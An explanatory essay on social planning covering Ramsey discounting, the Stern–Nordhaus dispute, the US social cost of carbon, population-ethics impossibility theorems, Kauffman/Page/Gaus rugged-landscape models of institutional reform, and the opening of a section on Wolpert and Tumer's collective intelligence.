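Several governments base their discount rate on a rule that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, start from a social welfare function that adds up utility over time:

W = ∫ e^(−δt) U(Cₜ) dt,

where Cₜ is the average person's consumption in year t. The parameter δ is the rate of pure time preference, which makes well-being count for less simply because it comes later. Utility follows the curve that Adler applies to well-being, with consumption in place of well-being and η in place of γ, so U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1 − η). If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

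Now suppose that consumption grows at a steady rate g. We can find the value of a dollar in year t in three steps:

- An extra dollar in year t adds Cₜ^(−η) to that year's utility.
- Consumption has by then grown by a factor of e^(gt), so the dollar adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much utility as it would today.
- Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt).

The result is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so

discount rate = δ + η × g.

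A future dollar can count for less because the planner cares less about later well-being or because later people are richer. If people become poorer, the growth rate g is negative, and a future dollar can be worth more than one today.

The rule assumes the planner knows how fast consumption will grow. If she doesn't know how rich her successors will be, she has a reason to set more aside for them, which lowers the rate. If growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², a standard extension subtracts 0.5 × η × (η + 1) × σ² from the rate. With η = 2 and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the reduction is about half a percentage point.

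### Stern and Nordhaus

In the mid-2000s, the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus used the same formula and reached very different conclusions about climate change. Stern led a review for the British government, and Nordhaus had built one of the first models to combine the economy with the climate.

| | Stern Review | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Aversion parameter (η) | 1 | 2 |
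| Growth of consumption (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

A planner with Stern's rate would pay over 50 times as much to prevent the damage. Drupp and colleagues put Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5 per cent, the rate his parameters give if growth slows to 1.5 per cent. At that rate the damage is valued at about $12,300 today, still a twentieth of Stern's figure.

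Stern treated the choice of δ as an ethical question. He agreed with Pigou and Ramsey that a person's well-being doesn't matter less because she is born later, and he set δ slightly above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Even a rate of 1.5 per cent makes one death today count as much as about 1,700 deaths 500 years from now.

Nordhaus chose his parameters so that his model matched the returns people earn on capital. If the city's money can earn 5.5 per cent a year elsewhere, $100,000 will grow to about $21 million in 100 years. Spending it instead on a wall that prevents $1 million of damage would be a poor way to help future residents. Nordhaus also thought that an economist should not impose his own ethics on the world, and he mocked the attempt as "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

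His argument about returns is strong if somebody invests the money and leaves the proceeds to the people who would have been flooded. If the city cuts taxes instead and its residents spend the money on holidays, future residents are flooded and inherit no fund. Markets also don't offer a single rate. According to figures that Drupp and colleagues cite, government bonds around the world returned about 1.8 per cent a year after inflation from 1900 to 2016, and short-term government bills about 0.8 per cent. Riskier capital returns more, partly because investors want to be compensated for the risk. An economist who takes the rate from the market still has to choose which market to use, and all of them exclude people who haven't been born.

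Stern's parameters also imply an awkwardly high rate of saving. Under the Ramsey rule, a society should keep investing until the return on capital equals δ + ηg. Suppose capital always earns 4 per cent and all income comes from capital. With Stern's δ and η, consumption should then grow by 3.9 per cent a year, which requires people to save 97.5 per cent of their income. With Nordhaus's, they should save about 31 per cent. Real economies also grow through better technology, which reduces the saving required under Stern's parameters. But the example shows that if we care equally about every generation, the first one may have to give up a great deal.

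The difference in δ explains only about a third of the gap between the two rates, although people often describe the dispute as one about whether future people matter equally. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent and kept his other numbers, his rate would have been 4.1 per cent, and the damage would have been worth about $18,000. The rest of the gap arises because Nordhaus expected people to become richer than Stern did, and assumed that the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer.

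A high η is more egalitarian because it gives more weight to the poor. It lowers the value of future damage only because future people are assumed to be richer. To be consistent, anyone who uses η = 2 to discount future damage should also count a dollar lost by a person in a poor country today as worth far more than a dollar lost by a person in a rich one.

### What the specialists recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed other specialists in 2014 to find out how far they shared these disagreements. They contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000, and asked each for a recommended discount rate and for each part of the Ramsey rule separately. By November, 185 had given figures and another 12 had sent only comments.

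| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.27% | 0% to 10% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.10% | 0% to 8% |
| Aversion parameter (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per head (g) | 1.6% | 1.70% | −2% to 5% |

Over three-quarters found a rate of 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. This is much closer agreement than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. But over a century, even differences within that range have large effects. A million dollars of damage in 100 years is worth $370,000 today at 1 per cent, $138,000 at 2 per cent and $52,000 at 3 per cent.

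The experts agreed less about the reasons for their rates. About 38 per cent put pure time preference between 0 and 0.1 per cent, as Stern did, while half put it at 0.5 per cent or more. When Drupp and colleagues applied the Ramsey rule to each expert's own answers, the result often differed widely from the rate the expert had recommended. Many explained that the simple rule leaves out things they care about, such as uncertainty and the growing scarcity of natural goods. On average, they said ethics should get 62 per cent of the weight in setting the rate and forecast market returns the rest.

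Fewer than a third of those contacted gave figures, though several tests found no systematic bias in the recommended rates as a result. A more basic limitation is that the survey covered economists who write about discounting. They know how interest rates behave and what the formula implies, but this gives them no special authority on how much people owe their descendants.

### The social cost of carbon

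The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies began using it regularly after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the Department of Transportation couldn't ignore it when setting fuel economy standards. The court accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero".

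The latest full federal estimate is in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). EPA projected population, income and emissions, and used a climate model to turn emissions into temperatures. It estimated the damage in three ways, averaged the results, and discounted the damage back to the year of the emission. For a ton emitted in 2020, this gave $120 at a starting discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. A measure that cuts emissions at a cost of $150 a ton is therefore worthwhile at 2 per cent but not at 2.5 per cent, even with the same climate projections.

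The EPA's discount rates fall over time because future interest rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. A dollar in 100 years is then worth either 37 cents or less than one cent today, about 19 cents on average. A single rate of 1.7 per cent gives the same value, although the average of the two rates is 3 per cent. Over longer periods, the lower rate accounts for more of the average value, so the equivalent single rate falls closer to 1 per cent.

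The previous central estimate, which used a 3 per cent discount rate, was $51. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* attributed the increase mainly to the lower rate and better science. The climate and damage models contain factual claims, which new evidence can correct. Averaging the three damage estimates was a choice of method.

The lower discount rate is harder to classify. EPA used Ramsey's formula but, like Nordhaus, fitted its parameters to market interest rates, which had fallen. Someone who thinks markets should set the discount rate would see the lower rate as a factual update. But deciding that markets should set it is a value judgment, as is EPA's decision to count damage outside the United States.

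EPA thought its estimates were probably too low because they omit most of the damage from changed rainfall, extreme weather, ocean acidification, and tipping points, where gradual warming sets off an abrupt change. Anything the models omit gets a value of zero, as the forest in Birch did.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the shared federal estimates and withdrew its documents. Within days the Department of Transportation stopped using the estimates, according to Columbia Law School's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon, Reverts to 2003 Circular A-4* (2025). In May, Clark (2025), acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies across the government in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer maintained a uniform estimate.

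| | EPA, 2023 | White House guidance, 2025 | What kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | A new climate model | Doubts whether human emissions are changing the climate | Fact |
| Money value per ton | $120 to $340 | None, except in rare cases | Method |
| Discount rate | 1.5% to 2.5% at first, then falling | Too uncertain; 2003 guidance applies where an estimate is unavoidable | Fact, method and value |
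| Whose losses count | Everyone's | Americans', unless the law requires more | Value |

Clark told agencies to consider emissions only as far as the law plainly requires, and not to put a dollar figure on the harm even when a court makes them count the tons emitted. He argued that such uncertain figures would mislead the public if they appeared next to more certain costs and benefits.

He has a point about the uncertainty, since nobody can forecast population and economic growth for centuries with much confidence. But the first uncertainty on his list is whether human emissions are changing the climate, which climate scientists regard as settled. Uncertainty is also a better reason to publish a range than to publish nothing. When an agency adds up the dollar costs and benefits of a rule, a harm without a dollar figure counts as zero, which is well outside EPA's range.

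Counting only American losses raises a different issue, because most of the damage from a ton emitted in the United States occurs abroad. The same is true of a ton emitted in China or India. A government may reasonably put its own citizens first, but if every government counted only the harm within its borders, each would allow more emissions than its own citizens would want all governments to allow.

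The guidance was still on the White House list of memoranda in July 2026. By then the government was also repealing many of the rules for which agencies had needed an estimate of the damage from a ton of emissions. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) ended all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February, under a new reading of the Clean Air Act in which the law doesn't authorize them. The legal argument for the repeal doesn't depend on how much damage a ton does.

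In September EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, effective 16 November. It relied mainly on technical and cost findings, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), and proposed to repeal the remaining standards. GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a review by Congress's audit office, reports that EPA put the savings at $160 billion in present value. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* examined the version EPA proposed in 2025 and found that harm to health outweighed the savings even before counting climate damage. The social cost of carbon therefore strengthened the case against that version, but the case didn't depend on it.

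In late October the administration announced that it would also rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). These appear to be the limits that EPA's 2023 estimates were written to support. In late 2026, the United States had no official social cost of carbon and fewer and fewer rules that called for one.

### When the number of people changes

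Policies on climate, housing and child benefits also affect how many people are born. The welfare function behind the Ramsey rule uses the average person's consumption, so a century with two billion people counts as much as one with ten billion who are equally rich.

Suppose one policy leads to a country of 9 million people with a well-being of 60 each, and another leads to 11 million people at 52. The total view ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being, so the larger population ranks higher, by 572 million to 540 million. The average view divides that sum by the number of people, so the smaller population ranks higher, by 60 to 52. When the population size is fixed, the two views always give the same ranking, because every sum is divided by the same number.

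The total view also requires a meaningful zero. The utilitarian in the valley could add 100 to every angler's number without changing her decision, but subtracting 20 from everyone's number here changes the totals to 360 million and 352 million, so the smaller country now has the higher total. Philosophers usually set zero at a life that is neither worth living nor worse than no life at all.

Economists' utility functions seldom set zero at the point where a life becomes worth living. When η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 1, the utility of consumption C is ln C, which is zero when C = 1. A person who consumes $500 a year therefore has positive utility if we measure consumption in dollars and negative utility if we measure it in thousands of dollars. The choice of unit doesn't affect the discount rate, but it can determine whether her existence raises or lowers total utility.

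The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of very happy people, the total view ranks some larger population, whose lives are all barely worth living, as better. For example, if a life at welfare level 1 is barely worth living, a trillion such lives have a higher total than 10 billion lives at level 90.

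The average view avoids this but has a worse problem. Suppose there are 1,000 people at 90. Adding another 1,000 people at 80 lowers the average to 85, while adding ten people who are tortured all their lives, at −100, lowers it only to about 88. The average view therefore ranks adding the ten tortured people above adding the thousand happy ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls a result like this the sadistic conclusion.

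### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Arrhenius asked whether any ranking of populations could avoid results like these, and proved that several sets of mild-looking conditions are inconsistent. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reports one of the simplest of these theorems. It has four conditions, each of which compares populations that are alike in other respects:

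- Quality: there is at least one population in which everyone has the same very high well-being, and which is at least as good as any population with very low positive well-being.
- Inequality Aversion: take any three levels of well-being and any group at the highest level. There is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good as leaving them unequal.
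- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- Dominance Addition: adding people with positive well-being, while also making everyone else better off, doesn't make a population worse.

The proof needs only four populations. The sizes in the table are illustrative, since the conditions themselves determine how large the populations must be.

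| Population | Who is in it | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 90 | 90 million | 90 |
| B | The same 1 million at 95, and 93 million more at 1 | 188 million | 2 |
| C | 94 million people at 2 | 188 million | 2 |
| D | 94 million people at 3 | 282 million | 3 |

1. By Quality, we can choose A so that it is at least as good as any population with very low positive well-being. This includes D, however many people D turns out to contain.
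2. By Dominance Addition, B is at least as good as A. The original million are better off, and the additional people have lives worth living.
3. By Inequality Aversion, C is at least as good as B if B contains enough people at 1.
4. By Egalitarian Dominance, D is better than C, because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off.

So D is better than C, C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A. If the ranking is transitive, D is better than A. But by the first step, A is at least as good as D, and the two claims can't both be true.

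Better information about well-being offers a way out of Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't help here because the planner already knows exactly how well off everyone is and can compare them freely.

### Giving up a condition

The usual reply is that we have to give up one of the four. Almost nobody wants to give up Egalitarian Dominance, since that would mean denying that D is better than C even though everyone is better off in D.

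Supporters of the total view give up Quality. They accept that D is better than A and that the repugnant conclusion is true. In their defence, a life at 3 is by definition worth living, and people who picture 94 million such lives may be imagining misery instead. Most of us are also bad at grasping large numbers, so we may intuitively underestimate how much well-being there is in D. However, a government with this view has a reason to keep increasing the population even as everyone's life gets worse, as long as total well-being rises.

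Giving up Inequality Aversion means keeping B and refusing to move to C. On this view, a million excellent lives can be so valuable that no number of gains among people who are barely getting by would justify losing them. This protects the best things in life from being traded away for tiny improvements. But it also implies that the gains to the 93 million at the bottom wouldn't justify the loss even if a thousand times as many people received them, which is hard to accept for anyone who gives priority to the worse off.

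The average view gives up Dominance Addition, because B has a much lower average than A. Critical-level utilitarianism, one of a family of views listed in *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (Vanadia and Shaw, 2022), also gives it up. It subtracts a fixed level from each person's well-being before adding, so a new life counts in favour of a population only if its well-being is above that level. With a critical level of 16, the countries of 9 million and 11 million people have equal value. A higher level favours the smaller country, and a lower one favours the larger.

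The critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, because people at 1 now count as −15 each. But it leads to the sadistic conclusion. Adding 100 people at 10, whose lives are worth living, lowers the score by 600, while adding one tortured person at −100 lowers it by only 116. Anyone who gives up Dominance Addition has to say that B is worse than A, although the original million prefer B and the new people are glad to exist. They can point to the huge inequality in B, but it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been in A.

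Of the four conditions, Quality seems to rest on the least certain judgment, because the lives of enormous populations are hard to picture. The other three can be tested on small groups. This is a reason to trust them more, but it does not prove them, and many people find the repugnant conclusion harder to believe than any argument for it.

Another of Arrhenius's theorems makes it harder to escape by rejecting the details of this one. Any complete and transitive ranking of populations must, it shows, accept at least one of six conclusions. The repugnant and sadistic conclusions are two of them. The other four are:

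- A population can be better than another of the same size even though it is less equal and has lower total and average well-being.
- A population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- Adding a group of people can be bad even though adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- No number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's fall from a life barely worth living to one slightly worse than nothing.

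Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one of these conclusions into an automated system while people disagree so much, and would rather leave some populations unranked. But a government that sets child benefits or plans for a pandemic can't wait for agreement, and Vanadia and Shaw point out that it is hard to take a position on such matters without contentious assumptions about population ethics. A planner who states her critical level at least lets others see her assumption and check whether a different one would change the policy.

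## Searching for the best society among interacting institutions

A planner who has chosen an objective still has to find a social state that scores well on it. Even 20 yes-or-no choices about a country's institutions, such as whether universities charge fees or cities can tax land, produce over a million possible combinations. Nobody can study them all, so reformers usually start from the country they have and look for improvements. How well this works depends on how much the institutions affect one another.

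### Kauffman's NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a simple model of this kind of search in the 1980s to study evolution. In the model, an organism has N genes, each with two versions. A gene's contribution to the organism's fitness depends on its own version and on the versions of K other genes. The organism's fitness is the average of the N contributions. Kauffman assigned the contributions at random so his results would depend only on N and K.

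The same mathematics applies to a society if we replace genes with institutions and fitness with whatever the planner wants to maximize. Two social states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. A state is a local peak if it is better than all its neighbours, so anyone who changes one feature at a time and accepts only improvements will stop on reaching it.

If K is 0, each feature has a better setting that doesn't depend on the other features. A planner can set the features one by one, in any order, and reach the best state. This kind of landscape is called a Mount Fuji landscape because it has only one peak.

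If the features interact, she can get stuck. Suppose a town is deciding whether to run frequent buses, charge drivers to enter the centre, and let shops open late. Here N is 3 and K is 2, so each policy's contribution depends on the other two. The numbers are invented, and the table adds the contributions instead of averaging them, which doesn't change the ranking.

| Policies in force | Buses | Charge | Shop hours | Total |
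|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Buses | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Charge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Late shops | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Buses and charge | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Buses and late shops | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Charge and late shops | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| All three | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |

The town starts with none of these policies and a total of 12. Buses alone would lower the total to 11, because most people would still drive and the buses would be half empty. A charge alone would keep shoppers away and lower the total to 8. Late opening alone would raise it to 16, so the town adopts it. Now the town is stuck, since adding buses would lower the total to 14 and adding the charge would lower it to 11. All three policies together would raise the total to 21, but the town would have to accept a loss first or introduce two policies at once.

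The starting point matters too. A town that has only the charge is in the worst of the eight states. Its best next step is to add buses, which takes it to 17, and adding late shops then takes it to 21. It ends up better off than the town that started at 12.

When every feature interacts with every other (K = N − 1), changing one feature changes all the contributions. Knowing a state's value then doesn't help to predict its neighbours' values. Each state has N neighbours, so the chance that it is the best of this group of N + 1 is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N states, so the expected number of local peaks is

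2^N / (N + 1).

The expected number of peaks is 2 for N = 3, about 93 for N = 10 and about 50,000 for N = 20. At N = 20, a planner who climbs to the nearest peak will almost certainly miss the highest one.

Interactions make the best state harder to find, but they also make it better, so she shouldn't necessarily want institutions that don't interact. If the contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1 and N is 3, the best state has an average value of about 0.67 when K is 0 and about 0.74 when K is 2.

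### Markets, bureaucracies and votes

Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, applied this idea to institutions. In his model, a society organizes each of several domains as a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democracy (D). To choose a firm to build roads, for example, it could hold an auction, let officials apply fixed criteria, or let elected representatives vote. With ten domains, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible societies.

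Page measures the distance between two societies by counting the domains they organize differently. Suppose the ideal society is MMMBBBDDDD, with a justice score of 100. MMMBBBDDMB differs from it in two domains and scores 80, while MMDMMMBBBB differs in eight and scores 90. The society much further from the ideal is therefore the more just of the two.

Page uses a university to explain how this can happen. The university has to assign professors to courses, set their salaries and give students places on courses. In its ideal arrangement, DMB, professors vote on who teaches what, the market sets salaries, and fixed rules determine which students get places. Its current arrangement is BMM, in which administrators assign the professors, the market still sets salaries, and students bid for places with a budget of campus currency.

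The bids show administrators which professors students want for which courses, which they can use to assign professors. If the professors voted on the assignments instead, the university would be closer to its ideal, but they might form blocs and trade favours, which could make the assignments worse. Without the bids, the administrators would have little information, and a vote might be better. The best way to assign professors therefore depends on how students get their places.

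People also carry habits from one institution to another. Someone who deals mostly with markets may get used to looking after her own interests, which can work well in a market but badly in a bureaucracy. If this effect is strong enough, an all-market society, an all-bureaucratic one and an all-democratic one can each be a local peak.

### Gaus and the pursuit of the ideal

Rawls thought philosophers should work out what a perfectly just society would be like to guide reform in unjust ones. Sen objected that we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing anything about the highest mountain. The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that people who always walk uphill may end up on a minor peak. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus used Kauffman's and Page's models to ask when reformers need an ideal.

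Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, explains that for Gaus, whether reformers need an ideal to guide them depends on how rugged the landscape is. On a landscape with a single peak, like Mount Fuji, they can just keep climbing. On a maximally rugged landscape, societies with nearly the same institutions can differ greatly in justice, so getting closer to the ideal doesn't indicate progress. Reformers need an ideal only on landscapes in between, where small reforms have fairly predictable effects but climbing can still lead to a lower peak.

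To place societies on a landscape, a person needs what Gaus calls a perspective. It has five elements:

- standards of justice, such as liberty or equality;
- the features of a society that matter to those standards, such as who sets incomes;
- a mapping from those features to a justice score;
- a ranking of societies by how similar their features are;
- a measure of distance based on that ranking.

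The mapping is the hardest part because it requires predicting how the features will work together and finding a way to weigh the standards against one another. A society's score is its height on the landscape, and the distance is its horizontal position.

Gaus gives an example with four domains. The table lists five of the 81 possible societies in the order one democratic socialist would place them, from the furthest from her ideal to the ideal itself.

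| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMBM | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| BMMM (today) | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| DMMM | Democracy | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| DMBM | Democracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | Unknown |
| DMDD (ideal) | Democracy | Market | Democracy | Democracy | 100 |

If citizens start voting on public goods, their society moves towards the democratic socialist's ideal. But incomes are still unequal, so the rich may dominate the votes, and justice falls to 40. If officials take charge of incomes instead, the distribution becomes fairer and justice rises to 60. She still sees this as a step away from her ideal, because it hands control of the economy to experts.

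She faces what Gaus calls The Choice, between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal further away. The ideal is less certain because we know most about societies like our own, a limit he calls the Neighbourhood Constraint. Social scientists have long studied market incomes, but nobody has lived in DMDD, so its score of 100 is a guess. Gaus also expects that people who got as far as DMBM would learn enough on the way to change their minds about the ideal, so they might have made sacrifices for a goal they no longer had.

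Comparing more distant alternatives quickly becomes difficult. With 20 domains, a society has 40 neighbours that differ from it in one domain, but 760 societies differ from it in exactly two and 77,520 in four. On a more rugged landscape, reformers may need to change more institutions at once to escape a local peak, but the results are also harder to predict. Page adds that the landscape itself shifts as technology, population and climate change.

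### What people with different perspectives can find together

The distances in the example depend on the perspective. If we count domains as Page does, BMBM and today's society are equally far from the ideal, since each differs from it in three domains. Gaus also imagines a perspective that places BMBM between today's society and the ideal, perhaps because any public control of incomes counts as a step towards democratic control. From that perspective, the reform that raises justice to 60 also brings society closer to the ideal, so The Choice disappears even though every score is the same.

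Page and the economist Lu Hong used differences like this in a 2001 model of group problem solving. Suppose one councillor considers changing one policy at a time. She can get stuck at 16, with only late shops. Another councillor treats the buses and the charge as a pair, so he considers either switching both or changing the shop hours. He wouldn't get stuck there, because switching both would take the town to 21.

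But he can get stuck at 14, with buses and late shops. His only options there are to replace the buses with a charge or to end late opening, and both lead to 11. His colleague would add the charge and reach 21. If they work together, they stop only where neither sees an improvement, and the only such state has all three policies.

This result follows almost by definition, since a group is stuck only where all its members are stuck. It also assumes that both councillors agree on the value of every state and that each can check the other's suggestion. These assumptions are more realistic for engineers than for citizens. Programmers can run two versions of their code to see which is faster, but a country can't do a quick trial of a constitution.

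One remedy is to average many people's rough estimates. Suppose the true score of a proposed society is 60, and three advisers estimate it at 45, 60 and 90. Their average, 65, is off by 5, while their individual estimates are off by 15 on average. In general, the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, here 375 − 350 = 25. Diverse estimates can therefore be useful even when most of them are poor. But the advisers have to be estimating the same thing. If one cares about equality and another about liberty, they may not share a true score.

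Gaus agrees that other people's perspectives can help us escape poor local peaks, but he thinks people with very different perspectives also find each other's suggestions harder to understand. They disagree about which societies are similar, how those societies would work and which one is ideal. He concludes that a society diverse enough to discover what perfect justice requires will never agree to pursue a single version of it.

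### A framework without a shared ideal

Gaus therefore recommends an "Open Society", a term he borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper. Its members share a framework of rules but not an ideal. In Wiens's reconstruction, its main features are that people may do whatever the rules don't forbid, each person decides for herself in areas such as religion and property, and markets let people exchange what they own.

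Some rules, such as those about violence and property, have to be the same for nearly everyone. Gaus thinks it is enough that almost everyone finds the existing version of these rules worth following, even if they disagree about which version is best.

Gaus addresses his argument to people who care above all about getting justice right. He thinks that if they chose to live only with others who share their view, they would lose the perspectives that could correct their mistakes. Ideas can pass even between groups that refuse to talk to each other. An evangelical Christian and a radical atheist may dismiss each other completely, but the evangelical may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. This works only if the people in the middle are willing to deal with both sides.

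D'Agostino (2018) questions the prospects of the Open Society under current social and political conditions. If opposing groups regard each other as pariahs, there may be no rules that they all find worth following. Gaus calls this one of the most serious threats to the Open Society today, but he thinks the hostility is largely political. American Democrats and Republicans still share many rules about bodily harm and property, and they cooperate in neighbourhood organizations. He would keep deeply disputed ideas of justice out of the law where possible and let regions differ more. This approach seems least promising for the disputes that cause the most hostility. Someone who considers abortion a killing, or a basic right, is unlikely to accept that the answer should depend on the region. Gaus claims only that decentralization could make the conflict less bitter.

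### Whether reformers really face The Choice

Neufeld and Watson, in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, doubt that followers of Rawls have to choose between local improvements and their ideal. Rawls favoured a "property-owning democracy", in which wealth is widely owned from the start. Neufeld and Watson list reforms that would make the United States more just by Rawls's standards, including public funding of election campaigns, universal health care and limits on inheritance. Each also seems to bring a property-owning democracy closer. They complain that Gaus gives hardly any concrete examples of The Choice apart from twentieth-century communist movements.

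Gaus replies that reforms that can coexist may still interact badly. He thinks that with enough interdependent institutions, a conflict between improvement and the ideal is practically certain. But this claim is about the whole landscape, while Neufeld and Watson are discussing the next few steps from where the United States is now. Even on a landscape with many peaks, some routes to the highest one lead uphill all the way, as in the example of the town that started with the charge. Whether the United States is on such a route depends on how its institutions interact, and neither side provides much evidence about that.

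Neufeld and Watson also argue that an ideal can be useful on Mount Fuji, where a smooth slope leads to a single peak. A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls might each see a mountain like this, but they would see different mountains. Describing life at each summit could help other people decide which one to climb. This is a good reason to think about ideals, but it concerns the choice of an objective rather than the search for the best state once an objective is chosen.

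Räikkä (2017) argues in *Gaus on Ideal Justice* that the Choice is often real, but that in many cases people can pursue both goals. A school can try to end bullying while handling its current cases. In one example, a principal sets up a committee for each task, and the money runs out before either committee finishes. She could probably have avoided this with a better budget. Money wouldn't help in Gaus's example, where the loss of justice comes from combining votes on public goods with unequal incomes. So Räikkä's point works best when two strategies only compete for the same resources.

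Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, makes the more basic objection that no contemporary theory of justice has the structure Gaus describes. Gaus's ideal theorist gives each society a justice score and separately considers how far it is from the ideal. Stone thinks even libertarians such as Robert Nozick, who attach great importance to an ideal minimal state, judge societies only by their distance from that state, without a separate score for justice.

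If Stone is right, Gaus has refuted a view that no leading philosopher holds. In his reply to earlier critics, Gaus had written that he meant only an interesting class of ideal theories, with Plato's *Republic* and Thomas More's *Utopia* as models. The practical problem also doesn't depend on what philosophers believe, because a political party that makes people worse off now for the sake of a distant goal has made The Choice, whether or not it has a theory of justice.

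### Whether the Open Society is an ideal too

Wiens thinks the comparison with mountains has encouraged philosophers to treat a society's justice like a mountain's height, which exists before anyone measures it. Gaus's model takes each society's justice score as given and includes little of the reasoning behind it, although people who disagree about the ideal society often disagree about that reasoning. Wiens compares the scores to the Human Development Index, which rates each country from its own data without comparing it with any other. He would rather start by comparing societies in pairs, which requires only a ranking.

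Wiens presents this as a caution, since every model leaves something out. But he thinks the omission kept Gaus from noticing that his own argument for the Open Society is much like other philosophers' arguments for their ideals. Gaus considers only societies whose members disagree deeply and can't foresee the results of large reforms. He ranks these societies by how well they accommodate diversity and sustain cooperation, and recommends the highest-ranked ones.

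Gaus prefers a rule that allows everything not forbidden to one that forbids everything not specifically allowed, because the first lets people try new ways of living without asking permission. Someone who cares more about equality than experimentation might rank societies differently. Wiens adds that Gaus hasn't shown that existing societies could become Open Societies without unacceptable sacrifices, which is the kind of gap that Gaus criticizes in other people's ideals.

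Gaus answers that almost every optimization would count as an ideal theory if finding the best available option were enough. He also points out that a plain ranking of societies doesn't include the distances between them, so The Choice can't arise in Wiens's model. He is right about the distances, and a framework in which people pursue different goals does require less agreement than a blueprint for a whole society. But he still has to rank frameworks to recommend one, and Helbing's alternative to optimization had the same problem.

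### What the model proves about justice

The formula for the number of peaks applies to landscapes with random values in which every feature interacts with every other. It proves that small improvements can easily lead to a state far below the best one, but it doesn't show how rugged any real society's landscape is.

Gaus cites fieldwork by the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom as evidence that real institutions interact. They found that the rules within an institution depend strongly on one another, and that changing a single rule can lead to very different outcomes. This is good evidence that K is above zero, but not that it is close to N − 1. Interactions also don't always create extra peaks. If every reform helps on its own and helps even more once the others are in place, there is only one peak, however many interactions there are.

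Whether a state is a local peak depends only on how its justice ranks against that of its neighbours, so reformers can get stuck there even if "twice as just" means nothing. The model therefore assumes less about justice scores than Wiens's criticism might suggest.

They need more than a ranking to decide whether to leave a peak. Suppose the democratic socialist can have BMBM, at 60, for certain, or try for her ideal and end up at 40 if the attempt fails. If the ideal scores 100, the attempt has the higher expected score when its chance of success exceeds one third. If the ideal scores only 70, the ranking is the same, but the chance must exceed two thirds. So she has to know how much better the ideal is and how likely she is to reach it. Gaus thinks we can seldom estimate such probabilities outside our own neighbourhood.

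Gaus's scores also let her rank any two societies. If she can't rank some neighbouring societies, her search may stop at a society that isn't better than all its neighbours, because none of them is clearly an improvement.

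## Turning one social goal into incentives for many agents

A planner who has found a good social state usually can't put it in place herself. She can't decide when each person drives to work, for example, so she has to give drivers a reason to travel at times that suit the whole city. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center studied this problem for systems of machines, such as groups of satellites or internet routers, which can be too large or too spread out for a central computer to direct.

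Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, start from a world utility G that assigns a number to every possible history of the system. Each agent also has a private utility, which it learns to increase by trial and error. The designer chooses these private utilities so that G rises when each agent pursues its own, instead of telling the agents what to do.

### Equal shares in a crowded bar

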